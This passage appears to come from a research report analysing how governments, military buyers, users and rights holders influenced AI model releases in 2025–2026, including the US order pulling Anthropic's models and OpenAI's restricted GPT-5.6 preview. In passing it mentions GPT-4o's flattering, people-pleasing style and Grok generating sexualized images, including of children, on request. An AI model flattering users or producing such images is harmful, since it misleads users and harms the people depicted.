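The company objected publicly on the day it complied. It wrote that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all launches by frontier developers. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe launches, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

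Access returned in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners"; Fable 5 stays off |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The partial return of Mythos 5 covered about 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

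Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. These commitments included proactively detecting and addressing security risks and cooperating with the government, DW reported. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

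Anthropic announced its own commitments to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. It described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, since it had already been letting the government test models before release for nearly two years.

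The effect on access is much clearer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 generally, as planned, protested when it had to reverse the launch, and restored the model the day after the controls ended, so the order caused essentially all of the 19 days without it. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this evidently did not protect Anthropic from a later order.

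It is harder to tell whether the order caused the stricter classifier. Anthropic had planned to find and fix weaknesses in its safeguards, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days partly for this purpose, so it might have blocked the Amazon technique anyway. But it regarded what the technique revealed as routine defensive work, so without the order it would have had less reason to accept the additional false alarms from a stricter classifier.

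It is also unclear why the government relented after 18 days. Officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, took a hands-off role, which reportedly reduced friction. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government also faced criticism from its own allies. The day before the controls ended, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported Sacks' warning that the government was departing from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. The new classifier may have satisfied the officials or given them a convenient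 reason to end an unpopular measure.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Officials approached OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Altman told employees about the plan on Wednesday 24 June, and OpenAI announced the preview two days later.

About 20 partners got access at first, some through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to Quartz (2026). Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but said they couldn't share how officials decided. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* adds that OpenAI planned to include more customers the following week, including some outside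 the United States.

OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement. In its announcement of the preview, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. Altman himself objected to officials picking the customers.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent during those weeks.

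No launch plan from before the request has become public, but PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access and paused the launch at the White House's request. If this is right, the request caused most or all of the thirteen-day wait.

OpenAI gave its own safety reasons for a phased release, which suggests that the government's request may not fully explain the limits. It also planned to use the preview to find out whether the new safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. But OpenAI published these reasons after agreeing to the request, when it had an incentive to present the limits as sensible. Politico's account may come from people who had an incentive to blame the government. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had planned a milder form of phasing, such as opening the model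 to paying subscribers first.

The size of the government's influence depends on which part of the two companies' behavior one asks about:

| What the company did | Would it have done this without government pressure? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report | Possibly, but perhaps less strictly |
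| OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in phases | Plausibly |
| OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public until 9 July | Probably not, if Politico is right |
| OpenAI let officials approve individual customers | Very unlikely |

M depends on how broadly the response is described. The broad description "OpenAI began with a limited release" has a high baseline probability and therefore a low M, while the narrower "OpenAI submitted its customer list for approval" has a baseline near zero and a high M. Both descriptions are accurate. The date of general release is the most useful response to study for someone who wants to know how long the public waited.

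### Whether the order made the request more effective

The Commerce Department shut down a competitor's models twelve days before Altman told employees about the request. The Information linked the two events, describing a "new normal" for companies about to launch powerful models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* also reported a source's claim that Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. If the claim is true, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request almost as an order.

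Altman told employees that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. By 24 June, Anthropic's models had been unavailable for twelve days, and nobody outside the government knew when they would return. OpenAI could accept a preview that Altman expected to last a couple of weeks, or launch to everyone and risk a shutdown of unknown length. In Harsanyi's terms, the order against Anthropic raised the apparent cost of refusing the preview, even though the order didn't apply to OpenAI.

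OpenAI might have agreed to the two-week restriction even without the example of the order against Anthropic. It had supported the May draft and was discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before that order. It also wanted a say in the design of the new review, and in its announcement it described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. It might therefore have accepted the restriction to stay on good terms with the government.

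Anthropic reportedly refused a request to pause its latest models, which led to the order. OpenAI accepted a request later, when it could see what refusing might lead to. This rough comparison fits the idea that the order made the later request more effective.

But the two companies also differed in other ways. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so its relationship with the administration was worse than OpenAI's. Officials also apparently asked Anthropic to withdraw or pause models it had already finished and announced, which is more expensive than releasing a new one slowly. We could separate the effect of the order from these differences if we knew how OpenAI responded to a similar request before 12 June, but no such request is on record.

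The order probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, given how soon the request followed and how Altman explained the decision to employees, but we can't tell from one case how much more willing. For example, the order could have raised the probability of OpenAI accepting the request from 0.7 to 0.95, or only from 0.9 to 0.95.

### Why two compliances out of two don't show that M is 1

Both companies did what the government wanted. These two cases provide information about p1, the chance that a company acts under pressure, but not about the baseline. They therefore don't show that American officials can decide when a model launches, in which case M would be 1.

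The two cases don't provide much information even about p1. If companies complied only half the time, both cases would still end in compliance a quarter of the time. The cases also differ, because Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Anthropic had strong reason not to break the law, having filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks earlier. Its compliance is therefore poor evidence of how companies treat requests, which leaves only one case of each kind.

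The count also leaves out the earlier request that Anthropic reportedly refused. If it is included, companies accepted one of two known requests and obeyed the only known order. This one refusal would lower p1 for requests from 1 to 0.5, though the new figure would be no more reliable because it rests on only two cases.

The larger gap is in the baseline, p2. It must be very close to 0 for Anthropic's withdrawal, so M for the order is nearly as high as p1. But p2 could be much higher for OpenAI's limited start. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April without any public demand, because of the same kind of ability that worried officials about GPT-5.6. If OpenAI would agree to a request with a probability of 0.9, and would have started with a small group anyway with a probability of 0.6, M is 0.3. If that second probability was 0.1, M is 0.8. The published evidence doesn't rule out either value,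 though Politico's report makes the higher M somewhat more likely.

### Federal review behind closed doors

Officials finished designing the voluntary review around the start of August, and White House staff discussed it with companies on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders did not know whether foreign governments could be among the trusted partners.

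Tucker (2026) reported the next day, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that members of Congress had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". At the end of the month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

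A government may have good reasons to keep such tests classified. An attacker could use a published test to work out which abilities officials fear most, and developers would be reluctant to hand over unreleased models if competitors could learn about them. But the rules about timing and the number of models reviewed are less sensitive, and without this information it is difficult to judge how the government is using its influence.

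The September accord, by contrast, is public. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that its internal controls include protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December officials and six companies set deadlines for some of the work under the accord, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the year and holding a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones requires a company to delay a launch.

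In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name the models or companies or give dates. These models may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it is unclear how many of the cases are new, or whether officials ordered the companies to hold the models back or only advised them to.

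If there are more cases, the known launches give an incomplete picture of the government's influence. But officials might also count a model as one they stopped when the company had already decided it wasn't ready. VandeHei's report makes it more likely that federal influence on releases is larger than the two public cases suggest, but it gives no way to estimate M, because nobody has published what the companies had planned.

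### The NSA's request about cryptography research

In early December, news outlets reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on using AI to break encryption. The agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue the work, in close coordination with the NSA, according to heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies' models had found weaknesses in encryption before release, but the agency was not reported to have asked for a change to any launch.

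VandeHei traces the talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a testing center in the Commerce Department that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

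On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement saying that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement announced no pause. The companies argued that testing models for these abilities gives defenders time to act, and noted that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. OpenAI's copy of the statement also describes restrictions on access to the findings and new safeguards to stop models from helping to develop attacks.

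The companies may have complied at least partly without announcing it. Pausing some work or moving it to small teams would satisfy much of the reported request. They might also have restricted access to such dangerous findings even without being asked. As in the chameleon problem, the agency's wishes and the companies' own interests may have led to the same behavior.

The statement does confirm that the government influenced, or at least had the opportunity to influence, what the public learned. The companies said they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and VandeHei reports that the talks stayed secret for months. The companies' discoveries also influenced the government, prompting the NSA to warn the public on 2 December that organizations should move to the newer encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected.

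## Pressure from customers and users

Governments also buy AI models, and a buyer can press a developer without any legal authority by threatening to take its business elsewhere. The threat is stronger if the customer supplies a large share of the developer's revenue and can leave easily. For example, a developer would find it much harder to refuse a bank that accounts for a tenth of its sales and could switch to a rival in a week than one that accounts for a thousandth, or whose own software would stop working without the model.

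Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Its two largest customers, which it did not name, each accounted for 12% of that, or about $550 million. Anthropic then became somewhat less dependent on any single customer, as none accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

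The cloud companies that resell Anthropic's Claude models could hurt Anthropic more than a single buyer could. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*, reported that sales through these companies grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that the companies could favor their own models. But Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, so they would lose money by harming it.

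Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that most customers can leave at any time. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by use and can spend less without cancelling anything. In practice, though, leaving can be difficult. When the software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, 47% said their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day.

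Customers may want a developer to release more or less, but they usually have more reason to push for more. A buyer who dislikes a new model can simply not use it, and so has little reason to ask the developer to withhold it from everyone else. Buyers have good reason to complain when they can't get a model they want or when it refuses too many requests. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency.

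In most of the public cases, buyers asked for earlier or wider access, though there are too few cases to establish how common each kind of request is. The main exceptions are cases where users objected to what another customer might do with a model.

### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to punish Anthropic unless it dropped two restrictions on the military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

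American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The full amount would be $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The military's terms of use were already looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

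In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

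The department did not want a supplier to have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic later wrote that it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use.

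On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which the department might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

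The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that no punishment would change its position on the two uses.

Hegseth's ban threatened far more than one contract because it could stop other companies from buying from Anthropic, which an ordinary customer can't do. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood, compared with the $4.6 billion it had taken in the year before. However, its sales then grew to $11.6 billion in the second quarter alone.

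Even with this threat, which it tried only once, the department did not get the two uses it wanted. Anthropic had kept its restrictions on them since the military began using Claude, so the baseline probability of dropping them was close to 0. M for this response is therefore roughly the chance that such a threat works on Anthropic.

The department was more successful with the other restrictions, which Anthropic was willing to give up, though it would probably have kept them if nobody had objected. In Barry's terms, the department could overcome mild opposition but not strong opposition. Customer pressure therefore partly succeeded, although the two sides never signed the contract that would have put the concession into effect.

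Judge Lin had to decide whether the government would have blacklisted Anthropic if the company had refused the terms without criticizing officials in public. She concluded that the government had not shown it would have. The department had accepted the same restrictions for two years. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". If Lin is right, the blacklisting was largely a punishment for speaking out. Such a punishment gives a company less reason to yield on the terms, because accepting them might not prevent it.

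Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had used two different laws against it. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of ..." as this kind of risk.

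On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

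The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that contractors who build on Claude face legal risk unless Anthropic wins.

The department took more than six months to leave Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Michael's September estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. The military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A threat to leave is less convincing from a customer that still needs the product.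 Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, it could leave any one of them more quickly.

The dispute had no visible effect on Anthropic's launches. Anthropic announced the limited launch of Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after the blacklisting. By mid-April the White House budget office was reportedly preparing a way for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to deploy it.

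### OpenAI's contract and the ChatGPT boycott

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. It already had a one-year contract worth up to $200 million, signed in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The new agreement covered classified systems and allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", nearly the same phrase Anthropic had rejected.

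OpenAI defended the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It argued that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's because they did not depend on contract language alone. The models would run only in the cloud, under safety systems that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would be involved. OpenAI also opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the government to offer other developers the same terms.

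On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower published in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The usual daily change over the previous month was 9%, Tech Digest reported.

The percentage doesn't measure how many customers OpenAI lost, because people who delete the app may still use the website or keep paying for a subscription, and others may reinstall it a week later. The app's downloads had risen by 14% before the announcement, then fell by 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday, a much smaller change than the rise in deletions. Claude's downloads rose by 51% on Saturday, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

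Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google also signed a letter, according to Townhall. A developer's own staff are insiders, so to the extent that their objections changed OpenAI's decision, external pressure explains less of the change.

On 2 March, three days after making the deal, OpenAI published additional terms. Axios reported that Altman had approached Michael to rework the agreement, and that the two sides had not signed the new language by the following day.

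| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained" monitoring of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with such data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | Excluded unless they make a new agreement |
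| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | No change |

The clause on purchased data probably matters most. Companies sell records of people's movements and habits, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles without wiretapping. The first version restricted the handling of private information mainly by citing existing laws, which left it unclear whether the department could use data it had bought.

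The new terms still leave room for disagreement. A ban on "intentional" surveillance might not cover information about Americans that the department collects while watching foreigners. The added language also begins with a reference to applicable laws, and a court might read it as prohibiting only what those laws already prohibit. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's messages that week raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. The Decoder reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the original wording left too many questions open and supported the revision.

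Companies rarely reopen an agreement three days after making it, so without the outcry OpenAI would probably have kept the original wording. Altman admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. But users, employees and commentators all objected during the same few days, so the timing doesn't show which group prompted the revision. The boycott might have been decisive, or OpenAI might have made the same changes to calm its staff.

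OpenAI also gave up fairly little in the revision. On 28 February it had already listed mass domestic surveillance among the uses it would not allow, and it reported that the department had no plans for any. The new terms mostly put into the contract what both sides said they intended. OpenAI kept the contract, so anyone who deleted ChatGPT because they wanted the company to turn the Pentagon down did not get what they wanted.

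OpenAI's revision and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic both concerned contracts and permitted uses, not releases or launch dates. The clause on intelligence agencies comes closest to a release decision, because it determines which parts of the government may use the models.

### GPT-4o, restored once and then retired

ChatGPT's users have had a more direct effect on a decision to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style, and they protested. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.

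OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. These complaints probably caused OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, since it would otherwise have had little reason to bring back a model it had just removed. The restoration gave subscribers about six more months with GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users objected again, and some tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

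| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of GPT-4o | ChatGPT's main model until its removal | 0.1% of users on a given day |
| Available substitute | GPT-5, which many of the protesters found colder | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Cost of keeping it | Probably low, since OpenAI had been running it days earlier | Continued work on a model few people used |
| Outcome | Restored for subscribers | Retired from ChatGPT |

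The fall in use looks like the most obvious explanation, but the 0.1% figure can understate how much the model mattered. If 200 million people used ChatGPT on a typical day, 0.1% would be 200,000 people. Most users could not have chosen the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, who matter much more to OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI had also made newer models the default, which reduces an old model's use even among people who like it.

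Better substitutes may have mattered as much. OpenAI wrote that the August complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a personality, including a friendly one. This probably satisfied many of the people who had protested the first time. The remaining protesters wanted GPT-4o itself, and OpenAI could offer them little short of keeping it. The first protest may therefore have contributed to the failure of the second. Determined users could also still reach GPT-4o through the API with some technical work.

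OpenAI wrote that it retired old models partly so it could concentrate on the ones most people use. The model's reputation for flattering its users may also have become an embarrassment, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason. Because all these conditions changed between August and February, comparing the two protests can't show how much each condition mattered. The protests do suggest that users have the most influence over a withdrawal soon after it happens, when many people still depend on the model and the company can easily reverse its decision.

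### What business customers ask for

OpenAI gave its business customers more time during the same retirement, without a public protest from them. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organizations on the Enterprise plan kept GPT-5 until 19 February, six days after most other users lost its standard versions. Organizations that rely on older models can also turn on access to some of them for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Business customers may have asked for this privately, or OpenAI may have anticipated their complaints.

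Business buyers have other reasons to want old models to last. Jan Karstens, a software executive quoted by ITPro, said that when the June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models, companies that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the others had to scramble. Charles Radclyffe, the head of another software firm, advised buyers to ask how much notice they would get before a major change to a model. If enough buyers required such notice before buying, developers might retire models later, but this would give them no reason to delay new ones.

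Security requirements can delay a model for a single customer. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it to support top-secret work. The department and the cloud providers also run their own tests on each new version of Claude before the department uses it, so the military may get a model months after the public does. Developers can also meet a large customer's requirements with a separate product and leave the general release unchanged, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its models for national security agencies.

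Customers can also put pressure on a safeguard by buying less. Fable's safeguards require businesses to leave confidential material with a supplier for 30 days, which many would rather not do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi lists Fable's data-retention issues among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic shortened the retention period to win these customers back, the customers would have changed the terms of a release without making any public demand.

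In January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a standard purchasing term by ordering that every contract for AI services permit any lawful use. Suppliers must accept the condition or give up the sale, and companies that decide not to bid may never explain why. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If so, the condition that failed with Anthropic may have met no resistance elsewhere.

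None of these buyers got a developer to postpone a general launch. That is only weak evidence that it never happens, because companies negotiate sales in private and neither side gains much from publicizing a dispute. For example, a bank might refuse to buy a model until the developer fixes a security flaw, and the developer might postpone the launch by two weeks and attribute the delay to final testing. The public cases therefore don't support either a low or a high estimate of M for business customers' requests about launch dates.

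## Pressure from the press, campaigners, rights holders and courts

Journalists and campaigners can embarrass a company or persuade someone more powerful, such as a regulator or large customer, to act. Copyright holders and bereaved families can also sue. These pressures usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one changed a product. One can still compare cases by asking who demanded what, how soon the company acted, what it changed, whether the change lasted and what else could explain it.

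### Grok's image tool

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), available in its own app and on Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could use Grok to undress people in photos, including children. Users made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

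Governments reacted within days. Lhomedet (2026) and LexisNexis listed the governments' early steps, and Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, published the dates of its own steps.

| January 2026 | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Complaints and press reports | A post from Grok's account promises to fix lapses in its safeguards |
| 5 | Ofcom contacts X | None yet |
| 8–9 | The European Commission tells X to keep its internal documents on Grok | X limits image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
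| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | None yet |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None yet |
| 14 | 28 civil society groups ask Apple and Google to drop X and Grok from their app stores | X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing |

X limited the tools to subscribers before any country blocked Grok, so the blocks can't explain that first step, though regulators' inquiries could. The step was also a small concession. It gave people a reason to subscribe, and the separate Grok app still made pictures for free, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) pointed out. Marketing-Interactive reported that Malaysia's regulator had demanded safeguards and complained that X's replies relied on users to report bad images. On 12 January, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake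 scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported only two national blocks, but other governments were clearly considering action.

The measures of 14 January are better evidence of influence. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) attributed them to a global backlash. One of the measures also helps to separate the effect of the law from that of bad publicity. X stopped users from generating such images only in countries where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The bad press was international, so a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to keep the images available where they were legal.

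Ofcom's dealings with the separate Grok app support the same conclusion, although xAI had no clear legal duty to act. British law did not let Ofcom investigate how people made images in that app, but after talks with the regulator, xAI blocked images there of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom reported in October 2026 that xAI had later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the app, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Worldwide press coverage probably did not cause these later limits, since they applied only in Britain. xAI may have expected Parliament to close the gap in the law.

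The limits did not stop Grok from producing sexualized images of people, though its public output changed most. A week after X announced the limits, the non-profit AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce such images, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Reporters later got them from the chatbot even after telling it that the subjects had not consented, but Grok's public account on X no longer produced them in such large numbers (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*).

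Without outside pressure, xAI would probably not have added these limits in January. It had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult images the previous summer. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, records that in September 2025 more than 30 current and former workers reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on request. xAI made no visible change in response during the four months before the scandal. It added the limits only after such images were public and regulators had become involved.

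### Sora 2 and the copyright holders

OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Copyright holders had to opt out if they didn't want their characters in users' videos. Users soon made clips of a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*). Three days after the launch, Altman promised rights holders a share of the revenue and controls "similar to the opt-in model" that the app already used for people's faces (*Sora update #1*).

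Under Dahl's timing condition, the best-known demand came too late to have caused this promise. The Motion Picture Association, which speaks for Disney, Netflix and other studios, published *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) on 6 October, and the statement already mentions the new controls. However, the studios may have complained in private first. According to Cartoon Brew, talent agencies and studios had been warning their clients to opt out. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) that the company had consulted rights holders both before and after the launch.

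Copyright law didn't change during those three days. OpenAI was already a defendant in many copyright cases when it launched the app, so it presumably knew the legal risk and accepted it. But millions of people could now see the clips, which made the coverage worse and gave studios evidence for a lawsuit. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". The timing therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI feared bad press or lawsuits.

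OpenAI faced two earlier disputes and gave way in the one where its critics had a plausible legal claim, though two cases are too few to settle much. In May 2024 it withdrew a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after she objected. In March 2025 critics attacked OpenAI's image generator for copying the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and the company appears to have left the feature running. Bloomberg Law notes that the law can protect an actress's likeness or a cartoon character but not a style of animation.

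Some observers doubted that OpenAI had yielded to pressure at all. In *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), the law professor Ed Lee called the reversal predictable and argued that OpenAI stages its launches to get as much coverage as possible. If OpenAI had planned the switch from the start, p2 was close to 1 and the rights holders' M close to 0. Chang replied that it was "absolutely not a press stunt", and Altman told reporters that the company had expected a different reaction, but both would have said so even if the switch had been planned. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please the studios. It later signed a three-year licensing agreement with Disney, which planned to invest $1 billion in the company.

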